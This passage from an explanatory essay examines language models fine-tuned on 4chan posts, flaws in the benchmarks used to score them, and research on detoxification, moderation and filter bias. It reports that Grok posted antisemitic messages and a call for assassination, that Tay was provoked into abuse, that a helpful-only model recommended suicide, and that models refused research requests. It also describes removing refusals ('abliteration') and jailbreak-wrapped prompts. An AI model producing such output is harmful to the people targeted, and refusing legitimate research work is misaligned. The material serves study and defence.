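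Kilcher called it a prank. He argued that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, so the posts had done little except puzzle them. He asked critics for a concrete example of harm, or at least of a likely harm that someone couldn't also cause with GPT-2 or the original GPT-J. He also argued that releasing the model hardly helped anyone build a hate-speech bot, because he hadn't released the posting code and most websites require a login.

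Kurenkov replies that a model already tuned to write hate speech saves a would-be abuser much of the work, and that a lack of documented harm a few days after release proves very little. Analytics India Magazine, in *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, partly sides with Kilcher, calling a mass letter against one independent researcher excessive.

Kilcher was right that his critics had no documented case of the bots harming anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* lists harm to users of the board only as alleged, and links to two news stories. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when nobody has looked carefully. Kilcher logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the logs to researchers, who could have checked whether threads became more hostile after a bot joined them. The best-documented abuse in the affair was by people who sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic and other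 hateful messages after Oakden-Rayner criticised the project. Kilcher condemned the messages.

Kilcher also defended the release as useful for research. One use he proposes is to detect toxic text $x$ by comparing how probable the two models find it. One way to write this comparison is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{GPT-4chan}}(x) - \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(x)$$

A positive score means the fine-tuned model finds the text more probable than the original does, so the text resembles /pol/. Kilcher describes his first results as promising. The obvious weakness is that the score measures resemblance to /pol/ rather than abuse, so a harmless joke in the board's slang could score high and a politely worded threat could score low.

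### Whether GPT-4chan was more truthful

Kilcher's most surprising claim was that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He based it on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the simplest version of the test, each question has four or five answer choices, only one of them true, and the model's choice is the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

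GPT-4chan scored 0.225 on this version, or about 184 questions right. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.21, according to HyperAI's *Truthfulqa*, which is about 172 right. Random guessing would score 0.226, or about 185 right.

The gap between the two models could be due to chance. With 817 questions, a score near 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is the size of the gap. Kilcher's model card marks a difference as significant when it exceeds the standard error, but equally good models often differ by that much.

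A more basic problem is that both models score no better than random guessing. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular falsehoods, and a model trained on a lot of web text gives them high probability. Larger versions of GPT-3 did worse than smaller ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks the popular falsehood on 20% of questions and picks at random from five answers on the rest. It gets 16% right. If fine-tuning removes its preference for the falsehoods, it picks at random on every question and gets 20% right, although it has learned nothing true. Kurenkov suspects that this happened to GPT-4chan, and points out that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would probably have raised its score even more.

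GPT-4chan also did better on the version in which the model writes its own answer. The board's style may have helped there, because an answer counts as truthful if it doesn't assert anything false, and a curt, sneering reply would pass. So would a refusal, an expression of doubt or a true but irrelevant remark. GPT-3 does badly under this rule because it nearly always gives a definite answer. 97.55% of its answers are informative, but only 20.44% are true.

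General distrust could also raise the score, since a poster who rejects whatever most people believe will reject popular misconceptions too, but it should lower the score on questions where the misconception is itself a conspiracy theory. The automatic judge for this version is a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was probably trained on little text like a /pol/ post, so its ratings of such answers may be unreliable. A higher truthfulness score on this test means little unless the answers remain informative.

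Vee credits Kilcher with exposing a poor benchmark. That was a fair point, and Mellor reports that Kilcher acknowledged the test's shortcomings. But Kilcher also told critics on Twitter that the model was more truthful than GPT-3 by standard measures, and Kurenkov could find no public statement in which Kilcher presented the result as a criticism of the test.

### The same posts on a newer model

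A later remake gives better evidence about truthfulness. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by further training Qwen 2.5 7B, a much more capable base model than GPT-J, on over two million /pol/ threads from the same archive. frzr-labs tested the model before and after this training with the same software. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
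| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 56.33 | 48.54 | −7.79 |
| Advanced mathematics | 36.30 | 27.78 | −8.52 |
| School mathematics | 79.83 | 75.89 | −3.94 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.25 | 72.44 | −1.81 |
| Graduate-level science | 36.28 | 37.50 | +1.22 |

Scores fell on ten of the eleven tests of ability, and the drop on TruthfulQA was the second largest. The TruthfulQA score here measures how much probability the model gives to all the true answers together. This differs from the multiple-choice score above, so 48.54% is not comparable with GPT-4chan's 0.225.

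frzr-labs suggests that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at choosing facts. That may be right, but forgetting could explain both this fall and GPT-4chan's rise. GPT-J came to the test with plenty of popular falsehoods to forget. Qwen 2.5 had apparently learned to avoid many of them, so it had more to lose. Training another copy of Qwen on the same amount of text from a politer forum would help to separate the two explanations. The large drop in mathematics looks more like forgetting, since satire about politics has little to do with algebra.

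The losses also contrast with the results of the controlled pretraining study, where adding 4chan posts left general ability roughly unchanged. The models in that study were trained on the posts mixed with ordinary web text, whereas Yotsuba was trained on them last, with no ordinary text to help preserve its earlier abilities. The study's models were also much weaker than Yotsuba, so they had less ability to lose.

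Many of Yotsuba's training threads also respond to images that the model never saw, and frzr-labs thinks this is a major reason for incoherent output. Some of a forum-trained model's errors may therefore have nothing to do with hostility.

### Assistant_Pepe

GPT-4chan and Yotsuba continue threads, whereas Assistant_Pepe is a chat assistant that answers questions, writes code and mocks the user. A developer who uses the name SicariusSicariiStuff released this series of models in 2026, aiming to maximise helpfulness and trolling humour while reducing positivity (*Assistant_Pepe_70B*, 2026). The developer promises that the model will roast users hard.

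The series is therefore one of the closest things to the missing experiment on text that abuses the reader, although its insults are meant to entertain. The model card includes no test of whether the model also gives malicious advice. Anyone with the weights could check by asking both this model and the one it was fine-tuned from the standard emergent-misalignment questions.

The developer makes a different claim, that 4chan data made the models more capable. This claim began with the 8B version, which the hosting company Featherless AI lists under January 14, 2026. According to AI-Radar's summary, the developer reported that this model outperformed NVIDIA's Nemotron, despite Nemotron's supposedly better training data, and that the 8B model's political leanings had shifted.

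But Featherless AI's *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026) gives the 8B model's starting point as an "abliterated" version of NVIDIA's release, which the same developer had already edited to remove the mechanism behind refusals. Featherless AI's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated* describes that edit as preserving the original's knowledge. If so, a benchmark that marks refusals as failures would score the edited model higher than the original even before any training on 4chan posts. Comparing Assistant_Pepe with the edited model instead of NVIDIA's original would avoid this problem.

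Published scores for the 70B model come from the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard, run by someone who uses the name DontPlanToEnd. Assistant_Pepe_70B scored 35.25 on NatInt, the leaderboard's measure of intelligence. Meta's own chat models of the same size scored 31.37 (Llama 3.3) and 30.87 (Llama 3.1), while Mistral Large, a bigger model, scored 36.21. Assistant_Pepe_70B ranked first among 70B models on the overall UGI score.

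The overall ranking is a poor measure of ability, because models score higher for answering questions that others refuse. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a user called Animus777 asked how to tell whether a model ranked high because it was clever or because it was uncensored. DontPlanToEnd replied that nearly all the questions were about censorship, which made raw intelligence hard to measure separately. The early intelligence score was an average of the questions on which larger models did best.

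The NatInt comparison may be fairer. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, DontPlanToEnd promised a separate set of intelligence questions that would give a model no reason to refuse. If NatInt resulted from that plan, refusals explain little of the 3.9-point gap between Assistant_Pepe and Llama 3.3. The gap is also much bigger than the half-point gap between Meta's two models, so it may well be real, but the scores don't show what caused it.

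The format of the answers may explain the result. DontPlanToEnd planned to have a program search each response for the correct answer, which might favor a blunt model over one that hedges. The rest of the training data may also explain it. The model writes code and helps with general tasks, so its data presumably included ordinary assistant examples, but the card gives no breakdown. Or the developer may be good at fine-tuning. Their earlier model, Negative_LLAMA_70B, reportedly had the highest score for its size in January 2025, and the card doesn't attribute that score to 4chan data.

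It is also unclear which model the 70B model was trained from. The card refers to a "Llama 3.1 70B base", which could mean Meta's base model or just the model the developer started with. If it means Meta's base model, the scores compare Meta's entire post-training with the developer's, and the 4chan posts are only one of many differences between the two.

The developer is most impressed by the 70B model's answers to two trick questions. One asks how a man without limbs washes his hands, and the other asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model got both right at the first attempt, although its training data contained neither the answers nor similar questions. The developer takes this as a sign of unusual lateral thinking.

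However, the developer had trained several variants with different strengths, and chose this one partly because it was good at lateral thinking. Suppose each variant had a 10% chance of getting both questions right by luck. With five variants, the chance that at least one would get both right is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the 4chan posts had taught lateral thinking, the 32B model trained on the same data would probably have shown some sign of it, but it never got both questions right, though it also started from a different model family. Selection is less of a concern for the leaderboard scores, because an outside evaluator produced them after the developer had picked the variant.

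Replacing the 4chan posts with text from a politer forum, while keeping the rest of the training the same, would show whether the posts helped. Someone who has already trained several 70B variants could easily run this comparison.

### Other releases and how many people use them

In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two models of 8 and 24 billion parameters, tuned from base models on 4chan posts mostly from 2023. v2ray left out /pol/ and describes the models' appeal as coherent replies, interesting topics and the fun of getting instant responses without visiting the site. Another developer, adamo1139, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in stages, first on other data meant to make it sound less like an AI assistant, then on filtered threads from several boards to teach it 4chan slang. adamo1139 judged the result informally.

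"Trained on 4chan" can therefore mean quite different things. A model tuned on technology or paranormal boards may pick up the slang and rudeness without much of the racial hatred that /pol/ is known for. None of these developers reports a toxicity rate, and the measured rates for other uncensored variants varied widely, so a model's name is a poor guide to how abusive it is.

Download counts suggest a small audience. One Hugging Face user's list, *Favorite Models*, shows 388 downloads for Assistant_Pepe_8B, with a note recommending it for "unhinged output". The same list shows about 3,660 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed. These counts leave out people who use a model through a hosting company or get a copy elsewhere, but the difference is large. Most people who want an uncensored model apparently want one that answers everything and stays polite.

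Yotsuba had six downloads in a month. frzr-labs approves each request individually and accepts only researchers, institutions and safety teams it can verify. The model's licence forbids showing the output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it, which would rule out a repeat of Kilcher's experiment. But frzr-labs also offers the model on a website. The original posts are still public, so someone who wanted a bot for harassment could train one without permission from frzr-labs.

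### Public chatbots that turned abusive without such training

GPT-4chan wrote abuse because Kilcher had trained it to imitate abusive people. Several public chatbots have written abuse without their developers intending it. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in 2016, where it continued to learn from its conversations with users. According to AI Business, a group of 4chan users deliberately sent it offensive messages, and it began to post offensive replies. Microsoft apologised and later launched a successor, Zo, which users also tried to provoke. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

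Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted a series of antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change to the software around the model, which it said was independent of the model itself. By that account, the posts required no new training. For about 16 hours, outdated instructions had told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist views.

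If that is right, the model could already write such messages, and a few lines of instruction were enough to make it do so. InstructGPT also produced toxic language when prompted to. One would expect this if safety tuning suppresses the ability to write abuse without erasing it.

xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A company has an obvious interest in blaming an old piece of code for its product's behaviour. And the instructions can't be the whole cause, because they didn't ask for antisemitism. Another developer's model might have responded to them with rude jokes and stopped there. xAI could test this by giving the same user posts to the same model with and without the disputed instructions, and to models with different safety tuning.

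In a second episode, on August 11, 2026, Grok posted a baseless accusation of a sex crime against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had apparently got it to repeat text from their own profiles. A model trained only on clean text could have done the same, so keeping hostile text out of the training data would not have helped. Checking each reply for threats before posting it might have helped.

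## Tests on practical tasks: moderation, detoxification and minority speech

Software that checks Grok's replies for threats before they are posted must recognise threats, and developers usually train such software on abusive text. Researchers have also used models that write abuse to steer other models towards politeness and to produce training data for moderation tools. Tests of these uses give some idea of what a developer loses by suppressing a model's ability to recognise or write abuse, or by leaving it out.

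### Steering with a hostile model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a toxic model to make GPT-2 more polite. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. When the original GPT-2 writes, all three models score every possible next token, and the method combines the scores:

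$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{toxic}})$$

A token's probability is proportional to $e^{z}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 2$. Suppose only two words can come next, with these invented scores:

| Next word | Base model | Clean model | Toxic model | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "neighbour" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
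| an insult | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The base model alone would write the insult 62% of the time, but the final scores reduce that to 3%. A word that the clean and toxic models score equally keeps its base score, so the method mostly leaves ordinary words alone.

On 10,000 harmless prompts, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.52 to 0.13. Most of the reduction came from the toxic model. Writing with the clean model alone gave 0.46, while steering with only the toxic model gave 0.19, though the text became much less fluent. Human raters compared single continuations and saw a smaller difference from GPT-2, probably because most continuations of a harmless prompt are clean.

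Training the toxic model on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics card, was enough to match the best earlier method. The helper models could be much smaller than the model they steered. They could also steer a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which at the time returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens.

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) used text generated by GPT-2 instead of labelled comments. They gave GPT-2 the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, collected 130,000 of its responses, and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them. At each step, the method takes the original model's ten most likely next tokens and favours those to which the toxic model assigns the lowest probabilities. Average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 49 to 26 on the toxic prompts and from 22 to 14 on ordinary story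 prompts.

The quality of this text is uncertain. The method ignores how the original model ranked the ten candidates, so it can easily pick the one ranked tenth. The researchers measured quality by the variety of words, which can be high even in incoherent text, and they used no human readers. They also ran the method in reverse, which raised toxicity on the toxic prompts from 49 to 58, so anyone who keeps a toxic model for steering has to keep it secure.

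Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses DExperts as a baseline and identifies the main drawback of DExperts as the need to run separately tuned helper models at every step. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, lowered $\alpha$ from 2 to 1.5 to get more natural text. In the two-word example, that would raise the chance of the insult from 3% to 8%.

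Newer methods more often steer the model's activations, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes. Because toxic language takes many forms, *CausalDetox* (2026) computes a separate correction for each input from similar examples, instead of applying the usual fixed one. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the input's numerical representation without access to the model's token scores.

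Developers can steer a model away from toxic output without training a hostile one, but they often still need hostile text. CausalDetox computes its corrections by comparing activations on toxic and non-toxic examples, and DPO needs toxic answers to use as the rejected responses.

### Machine-written abuse as training data

Collecting and labelling abusive text is slow and unpleasant, which is a reason to have a model write it instead. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested this on text detoxification, which means rewriting a rude sentence politely without changing its meaning. A website might use a detoxification tool to suggest milder wording before someone posts a comment.

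A detoxification tool learns to rewrite rude sentences from pairs of rude and neutral ones. Pletenev and colleagues used five models from the Llama, Qwen and Cogito families, with refusals disabled, to write rude versions of neutral sentences. They then fine-tuned a small rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested it on rude sentences written by people. The joint score for its rewrites combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency.

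| Training pairs | Joint score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Rude sentences written by people | 0.481 | |
| Machine-written, from the same collection's neutral sentences | 0.428 to 0.459 | 0.022 to 0.053 |
| Machine-written, from negative film reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 | 0.119 to 0.159 |

The largest drop, a third of the score, comes from the film reviews. Adding insults to an already negative review often distorted its meaning, and film reviews also differ from the test sentences in other ways. In the second row, which is a fairer comparison, machine-written abuse lowered the score by 5% to 11%.

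Pletenev and colleagues blame repetition. In one Qwen model's sentences, a single swear word appears over 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human sentences appears about 6,000 times. The human set also contains 390 different insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the machine-written sets.

Repetition is a plausible cause, but the number of different insults doesn't predict the scores well. The best machine-written set contained only 310 different insults. One of the film-review sets had 386, almost as many as the human set, but scored only 0.338. Making the most common swear words less frequent in the data and retraining would test the explanation more directly.

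The paper also reports a "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4.1. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of comparisons, and the low end of that range is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### Refusals as an obstacle

Pletenev and colleagues disabled refusals because ordinary chat models rarely agree to write abuse. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes sending each of three commercial models 3,400 direct requests for hateful training text. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them.

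More recent OpenAI models are just as strict. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent each of nine models 1,836 prompts about 34 identity groups. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B each refused about 1,520 of them and wrote no hate speech.

The two models may have refused very few ordinary requests, even though they answered only 315 and 316 prompts and half of all the prompts asked for neutral or positive statements. Two-thirds of the prompts were wrapped in a known jailbreak, which a model might refuse whatever the request inside it. Only 306 prompts were both harmless and unwrapped, slightly fewer than either model answered.

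An older open model from Mistral wrote hate speech in response to 1,253 of the same prompts. Refusals in the strictest models therefore inconvenience researchers who depend on those models, but do little to stop someone willing to use a weaker one.

Models can refuse even when asked to make text less abusive. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), researchers had models rewrite toxic sentences politely in several languages, and had to train a separate classifier to find and remove the refusals.

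### Using a model's caution as a detector

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) use the caution of Llama-2-Chat, a heavily safety-tuned model, to detect toxic conversations. They show the model a conversation and ask whether it would be safe to write the next turn. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5 relative to "yes", they count the conversation as toxic. The method needs no labelled examples and doesn't require the model to refuse.

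The researchers' detector averaged an F1 score of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that the detector finds.

The comparison probably makes the new detector look better than it is. All the harmless conversations came from one collection of friendly chats between paid volunteers, while the toxic ones came from other sources such as Reddit, so the detector could have told them apart by style. Some of the toxic examples were also replies that overlooked a user's distress. Perspective, which was built to find rude comments, unsurprisingly found only 20% of these.

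Cheruvu and colleagues then used the detector to clean training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on conversations, 30% of which had been poisoned with offensive replies, and measured how often the model answered toxic messages with toxic replies. The table gives the results for each way they treated the flagged conversations.

| Training data | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| No toxic conversations added | 8.8% |
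| Toxic conversations added | 50.8% |
| Flagged conversations removed | 28.2% |
| Flagged replies replaced with one polite stock reply | 0.9% |

Removing the flagged conversations eliminated only about half of the added toxicity, because the detector had missed some. Replacing the replies worked far better. A rude message followed by a decent reply shows the model what to do, whereas a deleted conversation shows it nothing. (The classifier that graded the replies misses about 40% of toxic ones, so all four rates are probably too low.)

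The full method adds a round of DPO that uses the toxic reply as the rejected answer. This helps most when the detector is poor. With OpenAI's service as the detector and replacement replies written to fit each conversation, DPO lowered the rate from 27.5% to 15.4%.

### Current models as moderators

Models that refuse to write hate speech still seem able to recognise it fairly well. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label text that other models had written, and compared its labels with human ones. Its F1 score for hate was 0.865. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had written no hate speech at all. The result is not a major advance for moderation, since TweetHate, an older specialised classifier, scored 0.864 on the same text.

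About half of that test set was hate speech, whereas real platforms contain very little. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, chosen to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful.

The rarity of hateful tweets alone makes automatic removal difficult. Suppose a detector finds 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would flag 261 of the 290 hateful ones and 1,994 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

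Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many others. The specialised classifiers did no better as automatic judges. Many of their mistakes were on tweets that were rude without attacking a protected group, or that quoted hate speech to object to it.

The classifiers were much more useful for deciding which tweets moderators should read first. The 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for each language scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. In the example of 100,000 tweets, a moderator would read 3,200 and find about 145 hateful ones, or roughly one in 22, compared with one in 345 across all the tweets. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that this kind of human review could reduce users' exposure to hateful English tweets by 80% at a cost of about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

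This result is encouraging for anyone who needs a model only to recognise abuse. The model doesn't have to be right every time, as long as a person makes the final decision and the ranking is about equally good for every group.

### Errors on minority speech

Moderation models often perform unevenly across target groups and languages. In Becker and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 0.959 for text about Christians but only 0.761 for text about Black people and 0.754 for text about Asian people. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave the same insult a toxicity score of 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

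Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) first showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that such errors can carry over from a classifier into a language model. They detoxified GPT-2 with four methods of the time, including further training on clean text and steering with a classifier. They then measured perplexity, which doubles when the model gives the actual next token half as much probability on average.

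One of the steering methods made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose 4.3-fold on those tweets, compared with 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in mainstream American English.

Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African-American English. Before detoxification, GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on harmless tweets in this dialect as on equivalent tweets in mainstream English. Under the strongest steering tested, the ratio approached 400. Human readers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

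The labelled comments were the cause. Annotators who don't know the dialect tend to mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities because it attacks them. A classifier trained on such comments learns to treat both the dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. DExperts used comments from the same collection, so it could well have the same fault, but this study didn't test it.

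Xu, He and colleagues tested their own method for this problem and found that mentions of minority groups, already very rare, fell by about half. On story prompts, the rate fell from 0.030% of texts to 0.014%, but 0.030% of 5,000 stories is only one or two. The evidence from 2021 is much stronger.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined systems that developers use now. They applied four pretraining filters (two word lists and two classifiers) to about 100,000 English web documents. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output during use.

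The table shows how often four of these seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned each group. It covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
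| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All four systems flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. The word list was the one used to build C4, so models trained on C4 probably have some of this bias. A list of slurs instead flagged sentences about cisgender people slightly more often than those about transgender people (5.7% versus 3.5%), because it contains few words aimed at transgender people.

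The word list flagged 76.8% of the web sentences about transgender people that some filter had already flagged, not 76.8% of all web sentences about them. These rates therefore can't show how much text about each group a developer would lose.

The highest figure is for sentences about Central Americans. The word list, which contains sexual terms, flagged 99.3% of them, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Many of these sentences may come from pornographic sites, in which case some of the flags could be correct. Even then, removing the flagged sentences would leave a model with less information about Central Americans.

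Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate how often flags are mistaken in general. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, and two people can't represent all the groups concerned.

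Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how doctors examine a wart. The sexual content was harder to judge. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify because the same word can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting from a friend. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general chat models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

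No system agreed with them reliably. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ran from −0.10 to 0.30. They were worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where almost every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

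The test was somewhat unfair to the systems. The community members were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the models apparently were not. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot rather than posts. The chat models were also one or two generations old.

Still, a real moderator often doesn't know who wrote a post either. Chance and Chang's results suggest that better instructions help only a little. When they specified in the instructions for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more accurate overall, though it was also more likely to let real abuse through.

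### The case for filtering

These errors are a stronger reason to improve filters than to abandon them. The people whose speech a filter misjudges are often also targets of the abuse it removes. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate speech to worse mental health and to attacks on refugees. They also found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months, so a developer who trains on unfiltered text can't assume that someone else has already removed the worst of it. In the small-corpus experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, removing toxic sentences also greatly reduced stereotyping, which benefits the same groups.

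Mistakenly deleting a post from a training corpus also does less harm than deleting it from a website, because the post stays online and the model loses only one sentence out of billions. The harm comes when the mistakes repeatedly fall on one dialect or group. Xu, Pathak and colleagues demonstrated this kind of harm by detoxifying an already trained GPT-2, so their numbers don't measure how much a model would lose if its pretraining data were filtered.

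The share of text flagged also depends heavily on the filter. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while one of the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and the other 0.4%. A developer could avoid many of the mistakes by dropping word lists, testing each filter on text by and about minorities, and replacing the removed text with other text from the same groups.

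Filters also miss a lot of abusive text. Stranisci and colleagues found 2,948 sentences that all four filters had let through but MD-Judge classed as toxic or demeaning. This weakens the case for filtering as a complete solution, but a filter that misses some abuse can still reduce how much of it a model learns.

### Four ways to control access

Developers have options between a model that writes abuse for everyone and one that can't write it at all. The table compares four arrangements, which they can combine.

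| Arrangement | What it keeps | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier beside a chat model that refuses | Recognition of abuse | Errors on minority speech; no help to people who need abuse written or translated |
| Helpful-only model for approved users | Recognition and writing | Leaks; harmful answers nobody asked for; unfair decisions about who gets access |
| Permission from the business that runs the service | Writing, where the business allows it | Careless businesses; jailbreaks |
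| Filtering abuse out of pretraining | Most general ability | Weaker recognition; errors on minority speech that are expensive to correct |

Nobody seems to have compared all four in one experiment, so the comparison rests on evidence about each of them separately.

A separate classifier suits the forum moderator best. It can't write threats, so a leak would do little damage, and the developer can correct it without retraining the chat model. Its weakness is that a platform relying on someone else's classifier could again see results change without warning. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool like Perspective has fallen, and it offers Perspective's users no direct help in moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues argue that no available replacement has both a fixed, citable version and clear documentation of what it measures.

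Restricted access to a helpful-only model would suit researchers like Pletenev and colleagues, who otherwise have to disable refusals themselves. But OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide in response to harmless questions, so users of such a model would have to be careful as well as trustworthy. Access limits work only while the developer keeps the weights private. By the time Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, other people had already posted copies of the model.

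The most flexible arrangement is to let the business that runs a service decide whether to permit abusive text. A company that makes writing software could allow cruel dialogue, while one that runs a homework helper on the same model could keep the default. OpenAI's default rule on abuse already allows for this. Withdrawing permission requires a new instruction but no retraining. However, badly chosen instructions can do harm. By xAI's account, a few such lines led Grok to post antisemitic messages in public. A classifier that checks the output could catch some of these mistakes, but it would have to distinguish a villain's threat in a novel from a threat to the user.

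Filtering is the only one of the four arrangements that can still have an effect after somebody downloads the weights and removes the refusals. It is also the hardest to adjust. If a filter has removed too much African-American English, the developer has to train the model on more of it, because instructions from a business or user can't fully make up for the gap. Filtering therefore makes most sense for models whose weights the developer plans to release, and least for models that stay on the developer's own servers, where the other three arrangements are available.

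The translator with the harassment case needs less than any of these arrangements offers, because the abusive letter already exists. OpenAI's rule on transforming user-supplied text would be enough for this case, and for the rewriting work behind SynthDetoxM, if it clearly covered abuse. Someone could misuse such a rule to translate threats before sending them, but they would have to write the threats first.
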